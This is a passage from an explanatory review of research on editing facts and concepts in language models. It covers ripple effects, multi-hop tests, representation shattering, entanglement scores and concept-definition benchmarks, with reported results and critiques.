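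P(B) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27

If an edit makes the model certain of A, that Green studied architecture, then P(B), the probability that he is an architect, should rise to 0.9. An edit that leaves P(B) at 0.27 makes the model incoherent, because it gives Green a 27 percent chance of being an architect while giving people who studied architecture a 90 percent chance. Bettors could exploit this by buying a ticket from the model for 27 cents, which pays a dollar if Green is an architect, and then selling it back for 90 cents, the price based on his studies.

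Less decisive evidence should have a smaller effect. If it raised P(A) only to 0.95, and had no other bearing on Green's job, P(B) should be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865. The inference also works in reverse. A model that learns that Green is an architect should raise its probability that he studied architecture from 0.1 to 0.09/0.27, or one third.

### A synthetic world with known answers

Nobody knows the right values for such probabilities in a model trained on the internet, so *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, by Hase and colleagues, uses a small artificial world in which those values could be calculated. The researchers took people, places and relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and specified which properties predict which others. For example, a person's school predicts their occupation, and their birthplace predicts their citizenship. A program wrote 204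 million tokens of text about this world, including some deliberate noise. They trained a transformer with 83 million weights on the text until it had memorised more than 90 percent of the 100,000 facts.

A separate Bayesian model learned from the same text by counting. To predict someone's occupation, it multiplies, for each school, the probability that the person went there by the share of the school's students who have that occupation, then adds up the results. An edit counts as extra sightings of the new sentence, either 1,000 or just enough to bring its probability to at least 0.95. The Bayesian model can then calculate exactly what probabilities the edited transformer should assign.

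Hase and colleagues edited the transformer by fine-tuning a rank-one addition to its MLP matrices, a method that other researchers had found competitive with ROME. The table covers the edits that should also have changed a second fact about the same subject.

| Questions about | Correct before the edit | Correct after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The fact that should change with it | 97% | 1% |
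| The same relation for another subject | 91% | 90% |

One test changed the school of a woman named Grace Stone Coates to San Salvador University. In the world used for the test, her most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited model learned the new school but did not update the occupation. It also did not accept the statement that the new sentence "is true". Across these edits, the average error in the probability of the second fact (here, the occupation) rose from 0.34 to 0.59.

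The model may have scored 97 percent before editing by memorising people's occupations, which the training text stated directly, rather than by inferring them from schools. If so, it had no learned link between school and occupation, and editing a person's school would not have changed their occupation. The model was also poor at "and", "or" and "not" before any edit. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better.

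### RippleEdits and MQuAKE

Two earlier tests used ordinary language models and consequences that follow with certainty. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced RippleEdits, a set of edits, each with questions about related facts. They illustrate the test's six criteria with an edit that gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

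| Criterion | What the edited model should do |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Name Prince as a sibling of Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | Include Carminowe's profession among those of Prince's siblings |
| Compositionality II | Name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records |
| Subject aliasing | Give Carminowe as a sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson" |
| Preservation | Still name Tyka Nelson as a sibling |
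| Relation specificity | Still give the same mother for Prince |

Cohen and colleagues favoured the editing methods by counting only successful edits and only questions that rested on facts the model already knew. ROME, MEMIT and MEND still averaged between 38 and 66 percent, depending on the model and the type of fact. They handled aliases well, scoring at least 86.8 percent. On logical generalization, ROME scored 53.8 percent in GPT-J for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5 percent for popular ones, perhaps because a famous person is connected to more facts that would have to change.

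Later papers disagree about which consequences are hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) identifies two-hop questions, which require combining the edit with another fact, while *ChainEdit* (2025) identifies logical generalization. Cohen and colleagues' results for GPT-2 suggest that the answer depends on the editor. ROME scored lower on logical generalization (26.5 percent) than on either kind of composition (about 38 percent), while MEND scored higher on logical generalization (39.1 percent) than on composition (17.0 and 13.6 percent).

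In most failures, the edit disturbed the related knowledge without updating it. Among 200 failures of ROME in LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, the model declined to answer in 45 percent of cases, gave the original answer in 20.5 percent, and gave another wrong or irrelevant answer in the rest.

The best scores came from a method that changes no weights. Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt, introduced by "Imagine that", and then asked the question. On LLaMA this beat ROME by 29 points on average. The model could evidently work out many of the consequences when the fact was in the prompt, so a lack of reasoning ability cannot explain all of ROME's failures.

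Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) used longer chains in *MQuAKE*, linking two to four facts into one question, such as "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak, the answer should change from Carrie Johnson to Akshata Murthy. They included only chains in which GPT-J knew every separate fact, asked each question in three wordings, and accepted a correct answer to any of them.

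| GPT-J | New facts recalled | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop, reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The first row shows that GPT-J often failed to combine facts it had learned in ordinary training, so even a perfect edit might not have scored much above 40 percent. ROME's 7.4 percent is still far below that. Letting the model write out its reasoning recovered part of the loss, probably because the model then writes the intermediate person's name, and the edit takes effect when the model processes a name.

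That also suggests why two-hop questions are hard for editors like ROME, which store the new fact under a key for the subject's name. For example, a developer might edit the name of Sunak's wife and then ask about the prime minister's wife. The question doesn't mention Sunak, so the model first has to work out who the prime minister is, and by then the computation may have passed the edited layer. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests GPT-J separately with the edited fact in the first hop and in the second, and tries edits at different layers.

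The old facts can also be recovered after an edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) describes a sparse mask that blocks selected weights in an edited model. After training on a small set of edits, the mask restored original answers for edited facts outside that set. This is good evidence that edits override old facts without erasing them, as Hase and colleagues suggested when they tested causal tracing. An override would also explain why facts that depended on the old answer do not change.

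### Editing the neighbouring facts too

If a model does not draw the consequences itself, an editor can work them out and insert them as further edits, as ChainEdit does with logical rules. But every added edit can also damage facts that should stay the same. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editors, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on GPT-J. On average, 62.5 percent of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same were wrong after the edit. With AlphaEdit, more of the facts that should have changed did so correctly (66.8 percent), but more of those that should have stayed the same were wrong (71.2 percent).

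Their own method, joint neighbourhood optimisation, begins by listing facts that should change with the edit and facts that should not. Where ROME searches for a single value vector, the new method searches for a whole group at once, and minimises

Σ −log P(new answer i) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first sum pushes each vector to produce its new answer. The second penalises large changes, especially when dᵢ is high, meaning that the fact's key points in nearly the same direction as a protected fact's key. The last keeps two values close together when their keys are similar (sᵢⱼ is large for similar keys), because a single matrix can't send nearly identical keys to very different values without a large change to its weights. The constants α and β set the balance between the sums. If too many vectors still fail to produce the right answer, the program refuses the edit.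 Otherwise, an AlphaEdit-style update writes the vectors into the model.

Huang and colleagues applied 839 edits from the RippleEdits benchmark to Llama 3 in sequence. Their method scored 72.1 percent on logical generalization and 72.4 percent on relation specificity, while the best rivals reached 63.1 and 58.7 percent. It refused 3.7 percent of the requests and scored 96.2 percent on the edited facts themselves, compared with 99.2 percent for AlphaEdit. With refusal switched off, it still led on logical generalization and relation specificity, at 66.4 and 66.5 percent.

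The rival editors received the same lists of neighbouring facts, so the improvement comes from planning the changes together. But a program outside the model produced those lists. RippleEdits also uses logical rules to write its questions, so part of the score may reflect how well an editor inserts the kind of fact it tests. Whether a consequence missing from the lists changes still depends on the model.

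### Training on the consequences

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) had the model produce the list itself. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them, and AGM belief sets contain their own closure by definition. Ordinary training raises the probability of the statements in the training text, but not necessarily of their consequences. Yet a model can often identify those consequences when the statements are in its prompt, as the "Imagine that" prompts had shown.

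The procedure starts from a seed statement, such as the false claim that country music originated in the United Kingdom. The model generates statements that the seed implies and others that contradict it. One implication is that country music and the steam train come from the same country. The procedure then selects which statements to treat as true and fine-tunes the model on them.

When the seed may be wrong, the program looks for the most probable set of truth values that contains no contradiction. Suppose the model gives "Meiji was the first emperor of modern Japan" a probability of 0.8 and "Meiji was the last Japanese emperor" 0.6, and classifies the two as contradictory. Calling both true would have a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, but the program excludes that option as inconsistent. Calling only the first true has a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, compared with 0.12 for only the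 second and 0.08 for neither. The program therefore labels the second statement false, even though the model gave it a probability of 0.6. For an edit, the program fixes the seed as true and discards any generated statement that conflicts with it.

The method was tested on Llama 2 with MQuAKE's multi-hop questions. When there were few edits, the best-performing version had the model first recall related background facts, then combine them with the new fact.

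| Method | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the edits | 0.7% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| MEMIT | 11.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Training on implications | 20.0% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| Training on implications with background facts | 41.7% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| Training on both sets | 30.0% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

Generated consequences clearly help, but less as edits accumulate. Conflicts between the benchmark's edits may have caused some of that decline. Zhong and colleagues corrected these conflicts in September 2024, after these experiments.

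The method also helped with a simpler failure called the reversal curse. After ordinary fine-tuning on statements like "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", the model correctly answered only 2.2 percent of questions like "Who is the child of Karen Lawrence?" With generated implications, it answered 48.3 percent. The gains were much smaller on pairs of names and descriptions, such as "the ninth Chancellor of Germany" (from 3.0 to 15.7 percent in one direction and from 3.7 to 10.7 percent in the other). A person who understands "mother" can reverse such statements without being taught each one, so the model's large gain from seeing particular reversed sentences suggests that training adds many related claims without teaching the model to reverse the relation itself. Akyürek and colleagues also generated only one layer of consequences and left the model to infer any that followed from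 those.

### Revising beliefs within a prompt

Models do better when they can read the new fact in the prompt, and *AGM-Bench* (2026) tests how rationally they revise in that setting. It gives seven language models 2,400 artificial reasoning scenarios in which new information may contradict what came before, and checks the answers against the AGM postulates. None of its experiments change a model's weights, so the results are not direct evidence about whether an edit or further training would spread to a fact's consequences.

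All seven models usually satisfied success and consistency. They often violated inclusion by drawing unsupported conclusions, and they dropped beliefs that the new information had not affected. They did worse after several revisions in a row and kept using statements that had been withdrawn. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on single revisions but deteriorated faster over a series. Both date from early 2025, so newer systems may well behave differently.

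The pattern resembles the result of a weight edit, where the new claim is easy to insert but the related beliefs are hard to update correctly. The two may have different causes, but the similarity weakens any assumption that a model has a sound procedure for revising its beliefs that editing merely fails to trigger.

### Edits with no settled consequences

All these scores rest on the assumption that someone knows the right answers. Hase and colleagues dispute that assumption for a large class of edits, and several of the 12 open problems in their preprint (13 in the journal version) concern it.

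Their plainest example is the claim that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and the edit doesn't determine which. Most edits that only deny a fact have this problem. An edit that says the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't determine where the prime minister lives instead. The problem is worse for more drastic edits, such as making the moon out of cheese, because nobody can say what else would then be true.

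Probabilities don't remove the difficulty, because they depend on what the model already believed. Suppose every raven an agent has seen was black, and only one object in the world remains unobserved. If that object turns out to be a green apple, the agent can conclude that all ravens are black. In a world with billions of unobserved objects, the same apple is almost no evidence for that conclusion. Two agents can draw different conclusions from the same observation and both be rational. Human judgement is a poor substitute for a calculation. Experts told that a new species is a vertebrate would disagree about how likely it is to be venomous, and if they split into two opposed camps, the average of their estimates would match nobody's view. Even in Hase and colleagues' synthetic world, the "correct" probabilities depend on a Bayesian model whose assumptions they chose.

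The objection also applies to tests that seem clear-cut. In one MQuAKE item, one edit makes James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E*, and another moves his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. "Beijing" is then scored as the correct answer to where the creator's employer has its headquarters. But the engineer James Watt died in 1819. A well-informed reader who learned that a James Watt had created a film from 2008 would assume that he was another man of the same name, and would not know who employed him. A model that gave the expected answer would be following the chain of database entries and ignoring the dates.

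Still, implausible edits can't account for all the failures. RippleEdits includes real facts that Wikidata acquired after July 2022. When ROME edited these into LLaMA, the model combined the new fact with what it had already learned about the fact's object in 47.8 percent of questions, compared with 74.8 percent when the fact was in its prompt instead. Some consequences also follow whatever else one believes. If Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Carminowe's sibling. Where the consequences are open, a tester can check that the answers agree without prescribing any of them. A model that has learned that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots may choose either country, but it should give both men the same one.

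## What does an edit do to the representations of other concepts?

Cohen and colleagues' tests of ripple effects showed that an edit can disturb related knowledge without updating it. To see how this happens, researchers compare a model's activations before and after an edit. The comparison is hard to interpret in a large language model because nobody knows exactly how its concepts were arranged before the edit. *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, by Kento Nishi and colleagues, therefore uses a small artificial world with a known structure.

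### A world made of rings

The world has 2,048 entities, identified only by number, and three rings. Each ring contains all the entities in a different random order. In each ring, an entity has eight relations, one to each neighbour up to four steps away in either direction, for 24 relations in all. For example, the relation "I_C2" means two steps clockwise in the first ring.

A program wrote 100 million training sequences by walking at random from entity to entity and recording each relation it followed. Some moves combined two relations. Nishi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next token in these walks, then asked it three types of question:

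- Direct questions covered facts from the training text.
- Logical questions covered reversed facts. The program had withheld one direction of some pairs, so the model might have seen that B follows A but never that A precedes B.
- Compositional questions combined two relations in ways the model had not seen.

Depending on the ring, the model answered 94 to 99 percent of the direct and logical questions correctly and 79 to 94 percent of the compositional ones. Memorising separate facts would not have produced such high scores on unseen questions. The activations also showed that the model had learned the rings. The researchers took one vector for each entity from the second layer and plotted them with Isomap, which reduces high-dimensional points to two or three dimensions while preserving distances along a curved surface. The entities formed a ring in the right order.

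### One edited fact

Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to change single facts. The edit ring contained the changed fact, the retain ring supplied facts for ROME to protect, and the test ring played no part in the edit. These roles rotated among the three rings. The rings' orders are independent, so a change in one implies nothing about the other two.

The distance of an edit is the number of steps around the ring from the old answer to the new one. To measure the distortion it causes, the researchers computed the distance between every pair of entity vectors before the edit (D) and after it (D'):

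R = ‖D' − D‖ / ‖D‖

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose three entities lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, with pairwise distances of 1, 1 and 2. If an edit moves the third entity from 2 to 3, the distances become 1, 2 and 3, and R is √(0 + 1 + 1) / √(1 + 1 + 4), or about 0.58. R is zero only if every pair stays the same distance apart. If two entities on a perfect ring swapped places, the ring would keep its shape but R would still rise.

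The table shows how one edit changed accuracy on direct questions about the test ring, in percentage points. The first column of results covers corrective edits, which replaced a wrong answer the model had learned with the right one. The other columns cover edits that replaced a correct answer with a false one. PMET is a later editor related to MEMIT.

| Editor | Corrective | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 |
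|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −21.8 | −1.8 | −67.0 | −76.1 | −77.9 |
| MEMIT | −6.5 | −1.2 | −51.9 | −64.0 | −70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | −3.8 | −0.9 | −47.5 | −59.6 | −66.1 |
| PMET | −2.0 | −1.0 | −43.4 | −44.3 | −52.7 |

Logical and compositional accuracy fell in the same way. With ROME at distance 4, logical accuracy on the test ring fell by 78.2 points and compositional accuracy by 80.6 points. In the plots, the ring of entities broke up, an effect Nishi and colleagues named representation shattering.

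Some damage to the edit ring was unavoidable, because a false fact about an entity's nearest neighbour contradicts what the model has learned about neighbours two, three and four steps away, and no intact ring fits all of these facts. But this can't explain why accuracy fell just as far on the test ring. The edit largely broke down the structure rather than producing a new order with one entity moved.

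Across the corrective edits, distortion accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in lost accuracy (r² = 0.905). With false facts, ROME's distortion of the edit ring rose about twelvefold between distances 1 and 2, and by another quarter by distance 4. Nishi and colleagues conclude that distortion increases with distance for every editor, but their figures support this only between distances 1 and 2. After that, distortion barely changed with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, though accuracy continued to fall. At distance 2, AlphaEdit also distorted the test ring less than a third as much as ROME did, but reduced accuracy more than two thirds as much. Distortion, as measured by R, therefore explains only part of the loss of accuracy. The researchers claim to have strong evidence, but not proof, of a causal link between the two.

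### Why one change moves many entities

ROME's formula shows how the damage spreads. Recall that the edit changes a matrix W so that the key k* returns a new value v*. For any other key k, the output then changes by

W'k − Wk = s(v* − Wk*), where s = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*

The number s measures how much k overlaps with the edited key, after C adjusts for the keys the editor is protecting. If s is 0.1, the other entity's output moves a tenth as far as the edited one's, in the same direction, and it stays still only if s is zero. The small transformer represents its 2,048 entities in vectors of 24 numbers, and even the longer keys inside its MLP have far fewer than 2,048 numbers, so most keys must overlap. Since s differs between entities, the edit moves them by different amounts and bends the ring.

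The shift is also proportional to the gap between the new value and the old one. This helps explain why distant edits do more harm, but it doesn't by itself explain the sudden jump in harm between distances 1 and 2.

Nishi and colleagues offer a similar explanation for large models. These models store unrelated facts in overlapping directions and arrange related concepts in shapes such as rings and hierarchies. A local change to the weights distorts any shapes that share its directions. AlphaEdit's null-space protection reduces this distortion but does not prevent it.

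### Months and cities in language models

Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, represents the months of the year roughly as a ring. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about the calendar, in batches of four. For example, the month eight months after January is September, and the edits changed it to August, July or June. As the false answers got further from the correct month, the ring in layer 19 became more distorted, and the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions on many subjects, gradually declined. The ring also broke up in Mamba, a model with 2.8 billion weights and a different architecture.

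These edits directly contradict the order of the months, so they were partly meant to distort the calendar. The falling exam score is better evidence of harm to unrelated knowledge.

A third test used the five largest cities in each of five European countries. The researchers used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that it placed each city in a different country, once in the country nearest to the correct one in the model's representations and once in the farthest. For example, moving Paris to Spain distorted the representations less than moving it to the United Kingdom, and both edits drew all the cities and countries inward. Across the 25 cities, moving a city to the farthest country caused 15 percent more distortion on average than moving it to the nearest. This agrees with the ring experiments, but the effect is small, and the plotted representations did not form a recognisable tree of countries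 and cities in the first place.

### Predicting which facts will move

If overlap spreads the damage, a developer should be able to predict it before making an edit. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, test this with a score called CLaRE (Critical Layer Representation Entanglement). They run each fact's prompt through the model and save the vector at the last token of the subject's name, in the last of the layers that causal tracing associates with facts. The score for two facts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

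CLaRE = (h₁ · h₂) / (‖h₁‖ ‖h₂‖)

The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Computing it requires only part of an ordinary run of the model, whereas an earlier score, GradSim, compares the full gradients that training on each fact would produce.

For each of three models, the researchers chose 1,000 pairs of facts. They edited one fact in each pair with five editors and measured how much the model's output for the other fact changed. They then ranked the pairs by CLaRE score and by this change, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which equals 1 when they match exactly. The correlation was 0.80 to 0.92 for the shift in the model's whole output and 0.70 to 0.85 for the change in the log probability of the original answer. For GradSim, the correlation was between 0.31 and 0.69. The output for the other fact hardly changed when a pair's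 CLaRE score was below about 0.7, but the change rose steeply above that score.

High scores often linked facts about different subjects. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship scored above 0.7 with 1,257 others in a collection of 11,427 facts. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9 percent of its links joined facts about different subjects. A locality test limited to the edited subject would miss most of these links.

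The correlations probably overstate how well CLaRE would do on randomly chosen facts, because the researchers picked pairs to cover a wide range of effects, which tends to raise a correlation. A second analysis in the same paper, with the same pairs and layer, gives only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama 3. A high score indicates a risk of damage, but damage doesn't always follow. After an edit moved Denmark's capital to London, the answer for Sweden's capital hardly changed, despite a score of 0.88. But the effects the paper calls minimal include a change of 1.43 in log probability for Poland's official language after an edit to Germany's, which is a factor of about four in probability if these are natural logarithms.

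Baser and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, but it fits the explanation from shared directions. It also suggests that in language models the harm is mostly to facts whose representations resemble that of the edited fact.

### Weak directions

A different account starts from the directions a model hardly uses. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, call it the Dimensional Collapse Hypothesis, and the paper's conference abstract calls it the Representation Space Collapse Hypothesis. They collect a layer's activations for n inputs, subtract the average and split the result into perpendicular directions. Each direction k has a singular value σₖ, and the activations along it typically have a size of σₖ/√n. If an edit changes the activation along that direction by cₖ, the relative change is

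Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ

Suppose n is 100. A direction with a singular value of 200 has a typical size of 20, and one with a singular value of 0.02 has a typical size of 0.002. A change of 0.01 is negligible in the first direction but five times the typical size in the second.

The paper's general theorem is that a change of a given size is relatively larger in a direction with a smaller singular value. This follows directly from the definition, so the argument depends on three assumptions: the activations have some very weak directions, each edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and the directions stay roughly fixed during editing. For layer 10 of Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), Ren and colleagues report a largest singular value of 302.6 and a smallest of 0.00000755, a ratio of about 40 million. Ordinary single-precision arithmetic can't reliably resolve a ratio that large, so the smallest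 values may partly be rounding error. "Collapse" is also a strong word for most layers, since the effective number of directions in layers 5 to 25 is still 76 to 80 percent of the total, though it falls to 25 percent in layer 31.

If every edit pushed the same way, the distortion in a weak direction would grow in proportion to the number of edits. In practice, the weak directions shift quickly as edits accumulate, which violates the third assumption. Ren and colleagues expect the actual damage to be worse than their formula predicts.

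The theorem does not show that later layers use the weak directions. To test whether the distortion matters, Ren and colleagues compared it with performance over a series of edits. With ROME, greater distortion went with worse scores on all four of their measures (correlations of −0.86 to −0.91). The relationship was significant for three of the four measures with MEMIT and for none with AlphaEdit. Distortion and errors can both grow simply because edits accumulate, so even the strong correlations are weak evidence that distortion causes the errors. The researchers call their framework a falsifiable hypothesis, not a conclusive theory.

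### How many edits can a model take?

The small transformer could lose most of its knowledge after a single edit, but language models are much more robust. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made CounterFact edits one after another and tested general ability on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Llama 2 (7 billion weights) scored 45.9 percent before any edits.

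| Edits | ROME | MEMIT | PMET | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.7% | 45.7% | 45.9% | 45.7% |
| 20 | 44.2% | 45.8% | 45.9% | 45.8% |
| 50 | 27.0% | 45.7% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 44.3% | 45.9% | 45.8% |
| 500 | – | 0% | 45.6% | 45.8% |
| 1,000 | – | 0% | 45.7% | 45.7% |

Guessing on MMLU would score about 25 percent, so a result near zero means the model no longer gave usable answers. After 100 ROME edits, the model answered an arithmetic problem with a string of fours. Scores on arithmetic, reasoning and common sense mostly fell at about the same point as MMLU scores.

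The number of edits a model can take depends on both the editor and the model. PMET left Llama 2's general ability intact after 1,000 edits but reduced the score of Mistral, a model of similar size, to zero after 20. MEND did no visible harm to Llama 2, yet Ren and colleagues found that ten MEND edits reduced the mathematics score of a reasoning model with 8 billion weights to zero. In the same model, ROME lowered the score by 2.7 points after ten edits and to nearly zero after 100, while AlphaEdit left it almost unchanged. The AlphaEdit result counts against the paper's broader claim that weight editing consistently damages core abilities. However, after a long series of AlphaEdit edits, the model's score on unrelated factual questions fell from 15.5 to 8 percent. A model's scores may also stay intact because the editor barely changed it. Li and colleagues measured general ability in these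 tests, not whether the new facts had lasted.

The amount of damage in the ring world therefore can't be used to predict the amount in language models. The small transformer has one suitable layer to edit and 24 numbers in each vector, compared with 4,096 in Llama 3.1. Its test questions also concern the same entities as the edits, while most exam questions concern things far from them. A larger model seems to help with some editors. In the Pythia family, which ranges from 160 million to 12 billion weights, Li and colleagues found that ROME did damage more slowly in larger models, but MEMIT's effect did not depend on model size. None of these studies edited a model with more than 14 billion weights.

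The mechanism generalises better than the specific numbers do. Language models are much less robust near an edit than their benchmark scores suggest, as both CLaRE's scores and Huang and colleagues' results for neighbouring facts indicate. A few edits can damage the concepts around each edited fact while leaving the model's general ability intact.

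## Can the definition of a concept be edited?

The edits described so far targeted single facts, and any change to a concept was a side effect. The 2006 planet decision instead changed the definition of a planet, and Pluto's status changed as a result. If a developer could edit a definition in a model the same way, one edit would correct many facts at once. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConceptEdit, a dataset for testing whether existing editing methods can do this.

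### Swapping one definition for another

In ConceptEdit, a concept is a name plus a definition, and an edit keeps the name but replaces the definition. The dataset has 452 concepts from DBpedia, a public database that arranges its entries in a tree of categories. It also lists 8,767 instances of these concepts, such as Victoria University Press for "publisher".

Each edit replaces a concept's definition with that of another concept. For example, "military person" can be given the definition of "jockey", which belongs to the same superclass (one of the 22 top-level branches of the concept tree), or that of "settlement", which belongs to a different one. The editing method receives the prompt "The definition of military person is", with the new definition as the answer.

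Wang and colleagues kept the three usual scores and added two new ones. They measured reliability as the share of the new definition's tokens that the model predicted correctly, and generalization as the same share across 20 other wordings of the prompt. They tested locality with the definition of an unrelated concept, such as bacteria.

To measure Concept Consistency, the edited model writes a definition and GPT-4 compares it with the old and new ones. GPT-4 scores the text 1 if it is closer to the new definition, −1 if it is closer to the old one, and 0 if it resembles neither. In a check of 50 cases, GPT-4 and a human judge disagreed on three.

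Instance Change measures whether an old member leaves the category. Let I be 1 if the model says that the member belongs and 0 if it says that it doesn't. Then

Instance Change = I before the edit − I after the edit

The question has the form "Whether Victoria University Press belongs to category publisher?" and follows two worked examples. A switch from yes to no scores 1, no switch scores 0, and a switch from no to yes scores −1. The reported score is the average over all concepts, multiplied by 100. If the answer switched from yes to no for 30 of 100 concepts and from no to yes for 5, the score would be 25.

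### Stating a definition and applying it

The table gives the results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023 with 7 billion weights, on swaps within a superclass. Each edit began from a fresh copy of the model.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Instance Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 89.60 | 84.53 | 0.66 |
| ROME | 92.46 | 70.92 | 92.75 | 32.74 |
| MEMIT | 91.18 | 78.47 | 89.89 | 30.75 |
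| New definition in the prompt | 89.20 | 87.38 | 76.92 | 3.76 |

Fine-tuning got a perfect score on the usual measure of learning the new definitions, but its Instance Change was 0.66, a net loss of three members across 452 concepts. ROME was less reliable at teaching the definitions but removed a net 148 members. Swapping definitions between superclasses gave similar results.

Teacher forcing inflated the scores for fact edits, but it can't explain this gap, because fine-tuning again did best when LLaMA wrote its own definitions, with 366 closer to the new definition and 71 closer to the old. The fine-tuned model could therefore write a new definition and still sort things by the old one. It seems to have learned an answer to requests for a definition, since it handled 20 wordings of the request but not questions about the concept's members.

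The gap varied between models. In Mistral, also with 7 billion weights, fine-tuning changed no memberships and ROME scored 10.62. In the older GPT-J, fine-tuning scored 19.25, higher than ROME's 14.16.

Unedited models also have trouble applying definitions they can state. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After a correct definition, they still misjudged whether an example fitted the concept more than a quarter of the time, compared with half for random guessing. That error rate is too low to explain why the fine-tuned LLaMA kept nearly every old member.

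*Beyond Prediction* (2026) reports the opposite gap. Models saw labelled examples of an artificial concept, then classified new cases and stated the rule. Their classifications were more accurate than their stated rules. On average, they listed 6.6 to 7.5 of the seven or eight available attributes as relevant, although the concepts used only three or four. Stating a rule and applying it thus appear to be partly separate abilities in these models, so an edit that changes one may not change the other.

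The prompt may also score low in ConceptEdit because it states the false definition without the "Imagine that" that Cohen and colleagues used. A model that still calls Victoria University Press a publisher may be treating the definition as a mistake, which is reasonable.

Wang and colleagues ran causal tracing on a few concepts in LLaMA and found that attention in the early layers seemed especially important for linking a member to its concept. They suggest that this could explain why editors that target MLPs change definitions more easily than memberships. But their version of fine-tuning also changed a single MLP layer, so the type of component edited cannot explain why its results differed so much from ROME's. Hase and colleagues also found that tracing results don't predict whether an edit will succeed, which is another reason to be cautious about this explanation.

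### What a revised concept of a planet must get right

Instance Change can't show whether the model is using the new definition, so ROME's score of 32.74 is not clear evidence of partial success. ROME stores its new value under the concept's name, and the membership question ends with that name. The answer "no" could come from the new definition, or from damage that leaves the model unable to recognise any member. Asking whether a jockey now counts as a "military person" would help distinguish these explanations, but ConceptEdit has no questions about new members.

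The planet decision shows how much else such a test would need.

| What must be right | In the planet example | Does ConceptEdit test it? |
|---|---|---|
| The definition | The model gives all three conditions, however the question is worded | Yes |
| Old members that leave | Pluto is no longer a planet | Yes |
| Old members that stay | Mars is still a planet | No |
| Borderline cases | A round body that has cleared most of its orbit is a doubtful case | No |
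| New cases | A newly found round body in a crowded orbit is a dwarf planet | No |
| Counts | There are eight planets | No |
| Links to other concepts | "Dwarf planet" is a separate category with its own members | No |

Instance Change would also give a higher score to the wrong edit here. Eight of the nine planets under the old definition keep their status, so a perfect revision, tested on all nine, would score about 11, while an edit that made the model deny that anything is a planet would score 100.

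ConceptEdit avoids this problem by swapping definitions arbitrarily, so that nearly every old member of a concept should no longer count as one. But giving "military person" the definition of a jockey is closer to giving a word a new meaning than to revising a concept. Nothing about soldiers has changed, and the model still needs a concept of a soldier under some other name. No swap in ConceptEdit tests a change like the International Astronomical Union's redefinition of a planet, which kept most of the old concept and tightened one part of it.

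Even with arbitrary swaps, the right answer is sometimes unclear. A soldier who rides in steeplechases fits the new definition of "military person" and should stay a member. The member lists also contain errors, such as an infantry regiment and a civil war under "military person". Wang and colleagues tried to select members that each model already recognised, which should remove some of these errors. They seem to have tested only one member per concept, although the dataset has about 19 for each, because all the published Instance Change scores match whole numbers of concepts out of 452. They also left out abstract concepts, such as emotions and rules.

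Other benchmarks could fill some of these gaps. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) describes methods that use a knowledge graph to check whether a hierarchy stays consistent after an edit, but notes that these benchmarks take a lot of work to formalise and are hard to scale.

### Moving a member to another category

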